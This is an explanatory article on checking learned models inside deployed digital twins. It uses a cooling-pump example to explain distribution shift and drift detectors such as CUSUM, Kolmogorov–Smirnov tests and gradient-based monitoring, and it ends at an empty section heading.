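# Validating machine-learning models inside deployed digital twins

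## What a deployed digital twin is and which parts of it are learned

A digital twin is a computer model of one physical asset, such as an engine, a pump or a ship, that takes in measurements from the asset and informs decisions about it. Unlike an ordinary simulation of a type of pump, a twin represents one installed pump with its present wear and load, and has to change as that pump changes. The term emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA co-led by John Vickers. Much of the early development took place in aerospace, where engineers used twins to track the structural health of airframes and plan engine maintenance.

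Many digital twins now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as equations or rules. It is usually a neural network. Such a part can be fast and accurate when delivered, then lose accuracy without any outward sign once the asset or its use no longer matches the training data. Owners and regulators therefore need ways to check it while the asset runs.

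### Model, shadow and twin

The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, is updated with data from that system, can make predictions, and informs decisions that have value. It adds that information must flow both ways between the asset and the model, and that the flow from the model to the asset may be automatic or go through a person.

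*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) uses an older, stricter scheme, which sorts the literature by how automated the data flow is between the asset and the model. In a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. In a digital shadow, measurements flow automatically from the asset to the model, but nothing flows back without human help. In a digital twin, data flows automatically in both directions. A program that warns an engineer, who then slows the pump, is therefore a twin under the National Academies' definition but a shadow under this scheme. DNV, a Norwegian organisation that certifies ships and offshore installations, has a definition more permissive than both. *Quality Assurance of Digital Twins* (Eriksson) gives it as a virtual representation that calculates the asset's states and supports decisions over its life. DNV grades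 twins from descriptive through diagnostic and predictive to fully automated.

The wider sense of "digital twin" is the useful one for validation, since a wrong prediction can do harm whether a controller or an engineer acts on it. In *Indolence Is Fatal*, Marquardt, Cleophas and Morgan (2021) also argue that both shadows and twins need extensive checking during operation, and add that automatic control leaves a twin more exposed to systematically faulty decisions. Full automation seems to be uncommon in published studies. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which fewer than 10% of studies demonstrate any feedback from the virtual side to the physical one. The share among working installations could be quite different.

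### One cycle of a running twin

In an invented example of the cycle, a cooling pump has a bearing that must not run hotter than 85 °C. A sensor sends one temperature reading every ten minutes, or 144 a day, and a neural network in the pump's twin predicts the bearing temperature ten minutes ahead. Its inputs are the shaft speed, the flow, the temperature of the incoming water and the latest bearing temperature.

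At 10:00 the readings arrive, and the bearing is at 78.4 °C. The twin first uses the readings to estimate the pump's state, which is the set of quantities that describe its present condition, including some that no sensor measures, such as friction in the bearing. Engineers often use a Kalman filter for this step. It averages the model's prediction with the sensor readings, giving less weight to whichever is thought to be noisier.

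Next comes the prediction. In general form the model computes

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)),

where x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) is the action, in this case the shaft speed. For 10:10 the network gives 79.0 °C. A controller or an engineer compares that figure with the limit and leaves the pump alone, slows it down or starts a standby pump. More ambitious twins try out several candidate actions on the model and choose among them. In model predictive control, a common version, the program plans a whole sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans afresh when new readings come in.

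At 10:10 the sensor reads 79.6 °C. The measured value minus the predicted one, here +0.6 °C, is the residual, and the cycle begins again from the new reading. (If someone had slowed the pump at 10:02, the bearing would have run cooler than predicted, and the residual would tell nothing about the network until someone reran the prediction with the speed the pump really had.)

When the pump's owner accepted the twin, its residuals had a mean of 0 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, so on average the network predicted neither too high nor too low. If the residuals were normally distributed, about 95% of them were within 2 °C of zero. These figures describe the pump as it was during acceptance.

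Marquardt and colleagues simulated both a production line and its digital shadow so that they could introduce differences between the two. The line had two manufacturing steps, with a backup workstation that joined in at the second step when the queue there reached eight items. With identical settings on both sides, chance alone made the queue lengths differ by around 1%. When the researchers removed the backup workstation from the line but not from the shadow, the gap in mean queue length grew to as much as 4.92 items. In another run, they corrected the shadow late. The relative difference exceeded 65% before the correction and fell below 2% after it.

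In a third experiment, the "real" workstation's speeds clustered around two values, as if a fast and a slow worker took turns, while the shadow kept a differently shaped distribution with the same average. A statistical test on the queue lengths narrowly found no significant difference (p = 0.051, against a customary threshold of 0.05). A twin can apparently match its asset on an averaged output despite a wrong assumption, and the assumption may only begin to matter when somebody uses the twin to evaluate a change to the line. Both sides were simulations, so the experiments show how such a gap can arise but not how often it does.

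### Where the learned components sit

Chen and colleagues note that a digital twin does not need machine learning if existing methods already deliver the predictions and decisions in the time available. When engineers do use it, the learned component usually has one of four functions.

The best-known learned component is the surrogate model, a fast approximation of something slow or poorly understood. A detailed physics simulation that runs for an hour can't help with a decision due in ten minutes, but engineers can run it many times in advance and train a network on the inputs and outputs. When nobody can write reliable equations, engineers train the same algorithms on the asset's own sensor records, as with the pump's network. The choice of data matters for later validation. Simulated data are complete and synchronised, but the surrogate inherits the simulation's errors. Field data come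 from the real asset but contain noise and gaps, and Chen and colleagues point out that records from a plant under control may cover only a narrow part of its possible range. A well-run pump seldom comes near 85 °C, so its network's training data include few examples of the temperatures that matter most.

A learned component can also correct a physics model without replacing it. The prediction becomes

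x(k+1) = f_m(x(k), u(k)) + δ(x(k), u(k)),

where f_m is the physics model and δ is a learned term for what the physics leaves out. The correction has to learn from field data, because only the asset can reveal where the physics model fails. The attraction is that a trusted model remains underneath. The difficulty is one of attribution: a wrong friction coefficient and a missing physical effect may produce the same mismatch, and the correction will absorb either.

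A virtual sensor uses measured quantities to estimate one that no instrument measures. Chen and colleagues describe a network that computes the temperature field inside a power-cable joint, including at points where a sensor cannot be placed, from the load current, the surrounding temperature and the heat-transfer conditions. Training such a network requires cases where the correct values are known, and these have to come from simulation or from a specially instrumented test piece. Once the virtual sensor is in service, there may be no reading to compare with its estimates. This makes it much harder to validate than the pump's network, whose predictions can each be checked against a measurement ten minutes later.

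The last job is to estimate faults or remaining life. Models for this job are trained mostly on sensor records from the field, paired with what inspectors found or the date a part failed. In one twin of a bridge crane in a steel plant, the software compares stretches of vibration, temperature and electrical signals with sequences from past fault investigations and alarm logs. Well-maintained equipment rarely fails, so there are few examples of failure, and engineers may add simulated faults to fill the gaps. Estimates can also take months to check, such as when a model predicts that a bearing will last another 4,000 hours.

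### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

Engineers distinguish verification, validation and uncertainty quantification when they check computer models. The National Academies take their definitions of these terms from an earlier US report on complex models. Verification checks whether a program correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model, including whether the code implements the intended algorithm and how accurately that algorithm solves the equations. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Uncertainty quantification estimates the possible error in a calculated quantity and how much each source contributes to it. A source can be a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or variation that would remain even with a correct model (aleatoric uncertainty).

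Verification is poorly suited to a learned component such as the pump's network, which solves no equations of heat or friction. One can verify that the installed software computes the same outputs as the network the developers trained, but that would not show that the outputs are close to the actual bearing temperatures. Validation therefore has to establish more. The acceptable error also depends on the twin's intended use. An error of 2 °C is harmless in a twin that schedules the yearly inspection but may not be in one that lets the pump run at 84 °C.

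Validation of a conventional simulation can largely end before the simulation is used. The National Academies argue that a digital twin must be validated continually, because the asset ages, sensors are replaced, the model is updated and people ask new questions of it. The asset may even reach states far from anything the twin's developers first considered. Chen and colleagues write that practice lags behind, and that in much of the literature developers build a surrogate, test it once on held-out data and deploy it with no explicit way to tell whether it stays accurate.

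### Two kinds of distribution shift

The set-aside data come from the same period and the same conditions as the training data, and that is the weakness of a single test. Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers trained a model and the data it meets in use. Write x for the inputs and y for the quantity to predict. Their joint distribution splits into two factors,

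P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x),

where P(x) states how often each combination of inputs occurs and P(y|x) states which outputs follow from given inputs, and how often. Either factor can change.

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a hot summer might raise the temperature of the water entering the pump to 30 °C, when the training records stop at 24 °C. The pump's physics is unchanged, but the network has to extrapolate, and its acceptance figures don't show how accurately it will do so.

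In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes. As the bearing wears, for example, it runs hotter at the same speed, flow and water temperature. The network's predictions become wrong even in conditions for which it had plenty of data, and its inputs may look normal. Chen and colleagues list ageing equipment, varying materials, new operating regimes and degraded sensors among the causes. A thermometer that begins to read 2 °C too high changes the relation in the data even though the pump has not changed.

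The kind of shift an event causes depends partly on the network's inputs. If the pump's network also received a vibration signal, wear might produce unfamiliar inputs. Without that signal, wear changes P(y|x) and can be detected only by comparing predictions with measured temperatures. Both kinds of shift can also occur together, as when a worn pump runs during a hot summer.

### Frozen and learning models

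Developers can respond to shift by letting the model keep learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes such "learning" AI, which adapts in the environment where it operates, from "learned" AI, which is static. The distinction depends on whether the algorithm remains under the designer's direct control. In a passage that Urban Air Mobility News quotes, the FAA says safety assurance for learned AI can be part of system design and validation. Learning systems may adapt in ways that make them perform worse, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile", according to an FAA passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

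Freezing the pump's network guarantees that the network in use is the one that passed the acceptance test, but the pump can still change as its bearing wears. A network that retrains itself every night might track that wear, but the acceptance figures would no longer describe the network in use. A middle option, which falls under model updating, is to replace one frozen version with another after testing.

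A digital twin keeps changing even when its network is frozen, because every reading updates the state estimate. Chen and colleagues also describe learned models that take physical quantities, such as stiffness or defect size, as extra inputs. The twin re-estimates those quantities from measurements, so its predictions track changes in the asset even though the network's parameters stay fixed.

Who must approve a twin depends on the asset. Aviation authorities, such as the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approve aircraft and their parts. Classification societies, such as DNV, are independent organisations that write technical rules for ships and offshore structures and certify against them. Notified bodies are organisations that EU member states designate to assess whether certain products, including some machinery, meet EU law before they go on sale. National nuclear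 regulators license plants and judge each operator's case that its plant is safe. These bodies are still working out what they expect of learned components. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* gives applicants a first set of objectives and states that it is not definitive.

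## How operating conditions depart from the training data and how this is detected

Parts wear, crews repair them, and owners run machines in ways that the training records never covered. Any of these changes can make an accurate network inaccurate, some over years and others within minutes. The slow ones are generally harder to detect.

### Causes of shift in engineered assets

Wear changes operating conditions slowly, making the pump's bearing run a little hotter each month. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the mismatch between a model and its plant to sensing. If a quantity that matters is neither measured nor inferable from other data, the model can't use it as an input, and any change in it shows up as unexplained error.

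A repair changes a machine's behavior suddenly, and often in the opposite direction from wear. Suppose the pump's network was trained on two years of records in which the bearing was already half worn. A new bearing will run cooler from the first hour than the network predicts. The gap will be even larger if an engineer has been adjusting the network to follow the wear.

Sensors age too, and their replacements seldom match them exactly. Hospitals have the same problem. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a new records system that changes the units and a new laboratory test whose results for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, are not comparable with the old test's. In a plant, the equivalent might be a flow meter with a different calibration.

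New operating regimes come from the owner's decisions or from the weather. For example, a pump may have to run faster because the plant now makes more product. A regime can also be new when each reading is ordinary on its own. High speed and low flow may both be common in the pump's records but never have occurred together.

When a surrogate is trained on simulations, its operating data differ from its training data from the first day of service. This difference is easy to overlook because drift detectors compare new data with a reference period. If that period is the first month of operation, the baseline already includes the gap between simulation and reality, so the detector will not flag it.

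The last cause is the twin itself, because people act on its predictions and so change the data. Dolin and colleagues describe a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted. The staff give extra care, the patient stays well, and the record now pairs high-risk features with a good outcome. A model trained on such records will underestimate the risk. In the pump example, an operator might open an extra cooling valve whenever the network predicts more than 83 °C. If the valve's position is not among the network's inputs, the new records will show cool bearings under hot conditions, and a network retrained on them would predict too low a temperature when the valve sticks. Adding the valve position to the inputs solves this problem, but it doesn't help with a network that predicts too high, because the operator opens the valve every time and nobody learns whether the bearing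 would have overheated.

### Measured losses of accuracy

To measure a loss in model performance, researchers need a model, a known change in conditions and the true outcomes afterwards. Hospitals and lenders have all three for many thousands of cases.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) used a large set of records from internal-medicine wards to predict which patients would die within 14 days. In one experiment, they trained the model on data from before 2018 and tested it on each half-year that followed, and its performance hardly fell. In another, they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52, and its performance dropped clearly as they tested it on mixtures with a growing share of patients from other age groups. A rule such as "retrain every year" would have suited neither case, because performance in these records depended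 much more on the patient population than on the passing of time.

*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2020) shows how long a loss of accuracy can take to appear in credit scoring. The study used data on 196,587 credit-card customers of a large financial company, 3,536 of whom defaulted within nine months of opening the account. Zhang, Bui and Apley trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data from 2003 to 2005, took 2006 as the reference year, and followed both models from January 2007 to August 2008, while the subprime mortgage crisis developed in the United States. The classification error stayed mostly within its normal range through 2007. It moved persistently outside that range only around January 2008, a month after the stock market had begun to fall.

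Neither dataset comes from a machine, so the performance a model loses on a hospital ward is weak evidence of how much it would lose on a pump. The same test designs can be used in a plant, though. An owner with stored records can train a network on the cool months and test it on the hot ones, or train it on the first year after an overhaul and test it on the last year before the next overhaul.

The average error in such a test can hide a loss of accuracy under one operating condition. Dolin and colleagues give a similar warning about average performance hiding a loss in one subgroup of patients. If the pump spends 2% of its time near 84 °C and the network predicts 3 °C too low there, the average residual shifts by only 0.06 °C. Often nobody checks deployed models at all. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug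 Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Monitoring the errors with CUSUM

Two figures describe how well a drift detector works: the average time between false alarms and the average delay between a real change and the alarm. Statisticians express both as an average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the detector signals.

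The simplest detectors monitor the prediction errors. The standard example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. For the pump, take each residual r(t), subtract the mean residual μ from the acceptance period, and divide by the standard deviation σ from the same period:

z(t) = (r(t) − μ) / σ.

Then keep two running sums, both starting at zero:

U(t) = max(0, U(t−1) + z(t) − k)

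L(t) = max(0, L(t−1) − z(t) − k).

The detector raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. U grows when the bearing runs hotter than predicted and L when it runs cooler. The constant k is an allowance that a residual has to exceed before it adds anything, so ordinary noise drains away instead of accumulating. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, in standard deviations. (Anyone who copies the formula from Dolin and colleagues' appendix should correct the lower sum, which has a sign error. As printed, it would raise an alarm after 11 readings with residuals of exactly zero.)

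The pump's residuals had a mean of 0 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C at acceptance, so z is simply the residual in degrees. Suppose wear moves the mean residual to +1 °C. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten readings might go like this:

| Reading | Residual (°C) | Upper sum U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
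| 8 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.7 (alarm) |

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm only when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. No residual here lies that far out, so the chart would not have raised an alarm.

JMP, a maker of statistics software, publishes average run lengths for both methods at these settings. The times in brackets are those run lengths multiplied by ten minutes, the interval between the pump sensor's readings.

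| Shift in the mean residual | CUSUM, readings to alarm | Shewhart chart, readings to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 (3.2 days) | 370 (2.6 days) |
| 0.25 °C | 139 (23 hours) | 281 (47 hours) |
| 0.5 °C | 38 (6.3 hours) | 155 (26 hours) |
| 0.75 °C | 17 (2.8 hours) | 82 (14 hours) |
| 1 °C | 10.4 (1.7 hours) | 44 (7.3 hours) |

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms, and SigmaXL, another software maker, also gives an average of 10.38 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

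A delay of under two hours is good for a bearing that wears over months, but the false alarms are more of a problem. One every 3.2 days is about 113 a year for one pump, or around 15 a day for a plant with 50 such pumps, and operators would probably stop checking them. Raising the threshold h helps a great deal because the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. By a standard approximation, h = 8 gives a false alarm about every two months and still detects a 1 °C shift in under three hours.

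An owner who worries only about overheating can drop the lower sum. According to SAS's *CUSUMARL Function*, the reciprocals of the two one-sided run lengths add up to the reciprocal of the two-sided one, so with h = 5 the upper sum alone gives a false alarm about every 930 readings, or six and a half days. After a repair, engineers can also start both sums at h/2 instead of zero. According to SigmaXL, it then takes 6.35 readings to detect a one-standard-deviation shift, with 430 readings between false alarms. The small increase in false alarms is worth accepting to find a badly fitted bearing within about an hour.

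All of these run lengths assume independent residuals, but readings taken every ten minutes from a heavy piece of metal may not be independent, because its temperature changes slowly. If the network has no input for a slow influence such as the temperature of the pump room, its residuals will stay above zero for hours and then below zero for hours. Suppose each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, fading geometrically after that. The variance of a long sum of residuals is then (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3 times its value under independence. The sums therefore reach the threshold far more often, and a rough calculation puts the average time between false alarms at well under a day instead of 3.2 days. The average detection delay changes less, because a 1 °C shift still adds about half a unit per reading, but individual delays vary more.

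One remedy is to set h by running the detector over a long stretch of real residuals from a healthy period, in their original order. Another is to use only one reading an hour, because most of the correlation has faded by the next reading. The published run lengths are then roughly right again, but they count hours, so false alarms are about 19 days apart and detection takes more than ten hours.

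CUSUM needs a label for every prediction, meaning the true value that the prediction is compared with. The pump supplies these labels automatically after a ten-minute delay. CUSUM needs almost no computation.

The method's weakness is that it reduces everything to one number. Chen and colleagues note that when a model has several outputs, a single error statistic can hide changes in individual ones. The method also misses errors that cancel, such as predictions that become too high at low speed and too low at high speed. A drifting thermometer can also go undetected, because the network takes the latest bearing temperature as an input. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too high, and each 1 °C rise in that input raises the prediction by 0.9 °C, the prediction rises by 1.8 °C and the residual changes by only 0.2 °C. By the table above, CUSUM would take more than a day to detect that change, and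 the alarm would be hard to distinguish from a false one.

### Comparing distributions

A second family of detectors ignores the errors and compares recent data with data from a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time. Take the temperature of the water that enters the pump, with n₀ reference readings and n₁ recent ones. For every temperature x, compute the share of reference readings at or below x, called F₀(x), and the same share for the recent readings, F₁(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves,

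D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|,

and the test signals a change when D exceeds

c · √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ n₁)),

where c = 1.36 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten days of reference data (1,440 readings) and one recent day (144), the critical value is 0.119. If 70% of the reference readings were below 20 °C and only 45% of today's are, the gap is at least 0.25 and the test raises an alarm.

The test's main advantage is that it needs no labels, so it would work just as well on the inputs of a virtual sensor whose estimates nobody can check. It also needs little computation, since it only has to sort the readings. Chen and colleagues cite two recent twins that use detectors of this family to decide when to update a model. One predicts the remaining life of tyres, and the other, a twin of a transport system, applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a moving window.

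In practice, false alarms occur on more than 5% of days. If the pump's four inputs are independent, testing each one daily gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm per day, or roughly one every five days. Correlation between successive readings is a bigger problem for this test than for CUSUM. Water temperature changes so slowly that 144 readings from one day may contain little more information than a handful of independent ones, so an unusually warm but harmless day will look like a new regime. A reference period that covers a whole year reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

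Testing one input at a time also misses new combinations, such as the high speed with low flow described earlier. Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole sets of inputs. It uses a similarity function s, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical sets of readings and close to 0 for very different ones, and computes

MMD² = mean s(reference, reference) − 2 · mean s(reference, recent) + mean s(recent, recent).

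If the two periods have the same distribution, a recent reading is about as similar to the reference readings as those readings are to one another, and the statistic is near zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, analysts pool the two samples, shuffle them, split them again and recompute the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. The method needs a lot of computation because it compares every pair of readings, and the analyst has to choose a suitable similarity function. Dolin and colleagues add that tests of this kind need more data as the number of inputs grows. The shuffling also assumes that readings are independent, so correlation between them remains a problem.

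Neither method can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Normal daily variation in the input data would probably hide wear that adds 1 °C to the bearing temperature. Chen and colleagues point out that window-based comparisons also have trouble with slow change. If the reference window moves forward with time, each month resembles the one before, and years of wear may not trigger an alarm.

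### Monitoring the gradient of the loss

Zhang and colleagues' method also uses the errors but keeps more of the information in them. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ until no small change would improve the fit to the training data, at which point the average gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is zero. If the relation between inputs and output later changes, a different θ would fit the new data better, and the average gradient on those data moves away from zero.

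For each new reading, the method computes the gradient at the fixed, trained parameters θ̂:

s(t) = ∇ log P(y(t) | x(t); θ̂).

For a network trained on squared error, this equals the residual, divided by the noise variance and multiplied by the sensitivity of the prediction to each parameter. It is therefore a whole vector of weighted residuals, with one entry per parameter. A moving average smooths the noise,

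z(t) = λ s(t) + (1 − λ) z(t−1),

and Hotelling's T² statistic condenses the vector into one number,

T²(t) = (z(t) − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(t) − s̄),

where s̄ is the mean gradient in a healthy period and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients. T² is a squared distance from normal that takes into account how much each entry usually varies, and which entries vary together.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold from historical data. They first check that the data are stable, then split them in time order. They train the model and estimate Σ on the earlier part. On the later part, they estimate s̄ and compute T² for every observation. For a false-alarm probability of 0.001, for example, they set the threshold so that 99.9% of those T² values fall below it. Estimating Σ on the same data used to set the threshold would make the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms.

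A simplified pump model shows how the gradient can reveal a change that the average residual misses. Let the model be θ₀ + θ₁u, where u is +1 at high speed and −1 at low speed, and let the pump spend half its time at each. After some damage, the residual r averages +1 °C at high speed and −1 °C at low speed. Its overall average is still zero, so a CUSUM of the residuals has no steady trend to accumulate. With a noise variance of 1, the gradient has two entries, r for θ₀ and r·u for θ₁. The θ₀ entry also averages zero, but the θ₁ entry averages (+1)(+1) = 1 at high speed and (−1)(−1) = 1 at low speed. T² therefore rises, and the θ₁ entry of the gradient indicates that the effect of speed has changed.

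In the credit data, T² stayed persistently above its limit from about March 2007, some ten months before the classification error did, for both the logistic regression and the neural network. This lead is impressive, but it comes from one historical episode, and nobody knows the true date on which the relation changed, so the early alarms can't be checked against it. Classification error was also a fairly weak comparison, because to count errors Zhang and colleagues had to turn each predicted probability into a yes or no at a cut-off of 0.1057, which discards much of what the model computed. A detector based on the probabilities might have narrowed the lead. The gradient method also did better in their further simulations, including one in which the relation changes but the error rate does not.

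The method needs as many labels as CUSUM, one per prediction. It takes more computation, but not prohibitively more, because each reading adds only one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, and a multiplication by Σ⁻¹. The main difficulty is the size of Σ. A network with 2,000 parameters has a covariance matrix with four million entries, and the matrix has no inverse if there are fewer observations than parameters. Zhang and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal, and for very large networks they suggest monitoring only the last layer's parameters.

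The theory behind the detector holds for small changes and for models whose parameters the data fully determine. Neural networks often don't meet the second condition. The T² statistic can also give false alarms. If the pump spends more time at extreme speeds, the mean gradient stays at zero but its entries vary more, which alone can push T² over the limit. A noisier sensor can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues recommend also plotting the individual entries, after a transformation that separates the effects of correlated parameters. In the credit data, the transformed entry for the model's intercept was above zero from about June 2006, meaning that customers with the same characteristics had become more likely to default.

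Chen and colleagues adopt this detector for digital twins, in a system that also updates the model and tests the update. They chose it because some networks predict several quantiles of a future measurement, for example the values it should stay below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. One reading doesn't provide a separate true value for each quantile, but it is enough to compute a loss and hence a gradient. Daniel Apley co-wrote both papers, so the choice is not an independent endorsement.

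### Detection without labels

A model that predicts a bearing's remaining life may run for thousands of hours before its first label is available. A test for changes in the inputs needs no labels, but it also raises alarms for harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues aimed for a detector that uses only inputs and raises an alarm only when the model has probably become worse.

Their method, called D3M, relies on disagreement between models. Many slightly different networks can fit the same training data about equally well. Where the data were plentiful, such networks mostly give the same answer, and on unfamiliar inputs their answers diverge. D3M produces the alternatives cheaply by treating the output of the network's last layer as a probability distribution and drawing random samples from it. The procedure has three steps:

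1. Train a classifier with such a last layer.
2. Take a batch of held-out cases from the original conditions, draw many sampled versions of the predictions, and record the largest share of cases on which any version contradicts the classifier. Repeat this for many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
3. In service, compute the same figure for each new batch without labels, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the normal values.

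Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a set of everyday photographs and two public medical datasets in which models are known to perform worse when moved between hospitals. The UCI Heart Disease data contain patient records from several hospitals, and Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue used to detect cancer. With a false-alarm rate below 10%, D3M detected the change on Camelyon17 in 89% of trials with batches of 10 images and in 99% with batches of 50. On the heart data, it detected the change in 25% of trials with 20 patients, not much better than the false-alarm rate, and in 69% with 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between repeated runs. A rival method, Detectron, reached 82% on the heart data with far less variation, but it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune a network during operation.

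On the internal-medicine records, D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods for the half-year batches after 2018, where the model's accuracy had barely fallen. For the mixtures of age groups, where accuracy did fall, it detected the change about as well as the best of the other methods.

Like the distribution tests, D3M cannot detect concept drift that doesn't change the distribution of the inputs. If a disease begins to respond differently to treatment while the patients' recorded data look the same, the sampled networks will still agree, even though their predictions are now wrong. D3M's guarantees therefore rest on assumptions about the kind of shift. D3M is also built for classification, so for the pump it could monitor a forecast of whether the bearing will exceed 85 °C, but monitoring a forecast of the temperature itself would require adapting the method.

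Dolin and colleagues argue for obtaining a few well-chosen labels rather than labelling every prediction or none, in a position paper that reports no experiment of its own. One approach is to select the cases whose labels will contribute most to a comparison of two periods, and they cite work showing that a test can do this and keep its stated false-alarm rate. Another is to use a surrogate label, such as hospital readmission within 30 days instead of 90, though a surrogate can itself drift. For a virtual sensor inside a pump casing, obtaining a label might require a shutdown and a technician with a probe. An owner who can obtain ten such labels a year would do better to choose the operating conditions for them than to space them evenly through the year.

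### What an alarm establishes

Dolin and colleagues separate two statistical questions that monitoring software often merges. The null hypothesis for the first is that the data have the same distribution as before. For the second, it is that the model's performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which someone must set according to how the model is used. Rejecting the first hypothesis does not show whether the second is true. With enough data, almost any difference in distribution becomes statistically significant. For two samples of 100,000 independent readings, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of about 0.6 percentage points between the cumulative distributions, which is too small to matter to an operator.

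Even an alarm based on errors doesn't show whether the network is still accurate enough for its purpose, because the same residuals, and therefore the same alarm, can occur in uses that tolerate different errors. When the pump's mean residual moves to +1 °C, a CUSUM alarm is correct, because the network now predicts 1 °C too low on average. The mean absolute error grows from 0.80 °C to 1.17 °C if the residuals are normally distributed. If the twin only schedules the yearly inspection and its specification allows 1.5 °C, the network is still good enough. It is also good enough if the twin controls a pump with a predicted bearing temperature of 79 °C, since a bearing that is really at 80 °C remains far from its limit of 85 °C. But if the twin lets the pump run whenever the prediction is 84 °C or less, the chance of exceeding the limit at a prediction of exactly 84 °C has risen from 16% to 50%,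 and somebody should take the network out of use.

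## Checking a running twin against its asset's measurements

Engineers check whether a twin is still accurate enough for its job by comparing its predictions with the asset's measurements and judging the difference against a tolerance. Continuous validation means doing this repeatedly while the asset runs. Hua, Lazarova-Molnar and Francis (2022), in *Validation of Digital Twins*, found no systematic method for it. Like the National Academies, they wanted validation repeated throughout the twin's life, and they listed several open problems. The asset may change while the twin is still analysing the last data, a new operating goal means stopping work to reconfigure the model by hand, and twins have no effective way to report that their own model has become invalid.

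Progress in monitoring running twins has been modest. *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Lucio, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) selected 25 core studies, about ten of which proposed a method for monitoring validity during operation. It cites an earlier review of more than 70 applications that found only one with any periodic evaluation after installation. Most of the newer methods raise an alarm but include no procedure for adapting the model afterwards. None of the studies reported a false-alarm rate, and most used simulations or laboratory equipment, so there is little evidence yet about how well these methods work in a plant.

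### Replaying the recorded inputs

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Record the asset's starting state, every input it received over a chosen period, and its measured response.
2. Start the twin from the same state and give it the same inputs.
3. Align the measured and simulated series in time.
4. Compute a distance between them.
5. Compare the distance with a tolerance.

Hua and colleagues use the term "logic validation" for giving a twin the same inputs as its asset and comparing the twin's outputs with the asset's measurements. Sharing inputs rules out gaps that arise only because, for example, the twin assumed a cooler day than the asset had.

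The comparison period depends on the machine. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) treats each complete job as one experiment when a machine alternates between working and standing idle. A machine that never stops, like the cooling pump, needs an artificial period, such as the last four hours or the time since its speed last changed.

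The pump's twin already makes a short replay every ten minutes, since each prediction starts from the latest measured temperature. A longer replay gives the network only the first temperature and then feeds its own predictions back in, along with the recorded speed, flow and water temperature. The difference matters for the thermometer that reads 2 °C too high, which CUSUM could barely detect because it shifts the ten-minute residual by only 0.2 °C. In a replay of n steps, the error in the starting temperature fades by a tenth at each step, so the average gap is

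2 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) °C,

which comes to 1.3 °C after 10 steps and 1.8 °C after 24 steps, or four hours.

Random errors also build up during a replay. If the ten-minute errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 °C, the gap at the end of a four-hour replay has a standard deviation of about 2.3 °C. Engineers would have to average many replays to see the drift, and they would see it no sooner than by averaging the ten-minute residuals. But the replays would let them estimate the drift at nearly its full size and compare it directly with the 85 °C limit. They still wouldn't know whether the thermometer or the pump had changed.

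Alignment should correct only clock errors. If the logger's clock runs ten minutes late while the bearing warms by 1 °C every ten minutes, every residual is wrong by 1 °C even though the network is right. A recorded event such as a pump start gives both series a common reference point. Some researchers also use dynamic time warping, which can match a sample in one series to samples at other times in the other. Mertens and Denil accept this for production lines, where the number of finished parts matters more than exactly when they are finished. They reject it for physical motion, where a late response is itself an error. A pump twin that predicted overheating half an hour late could pass a warped comparison.

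### Metrics and tolerances

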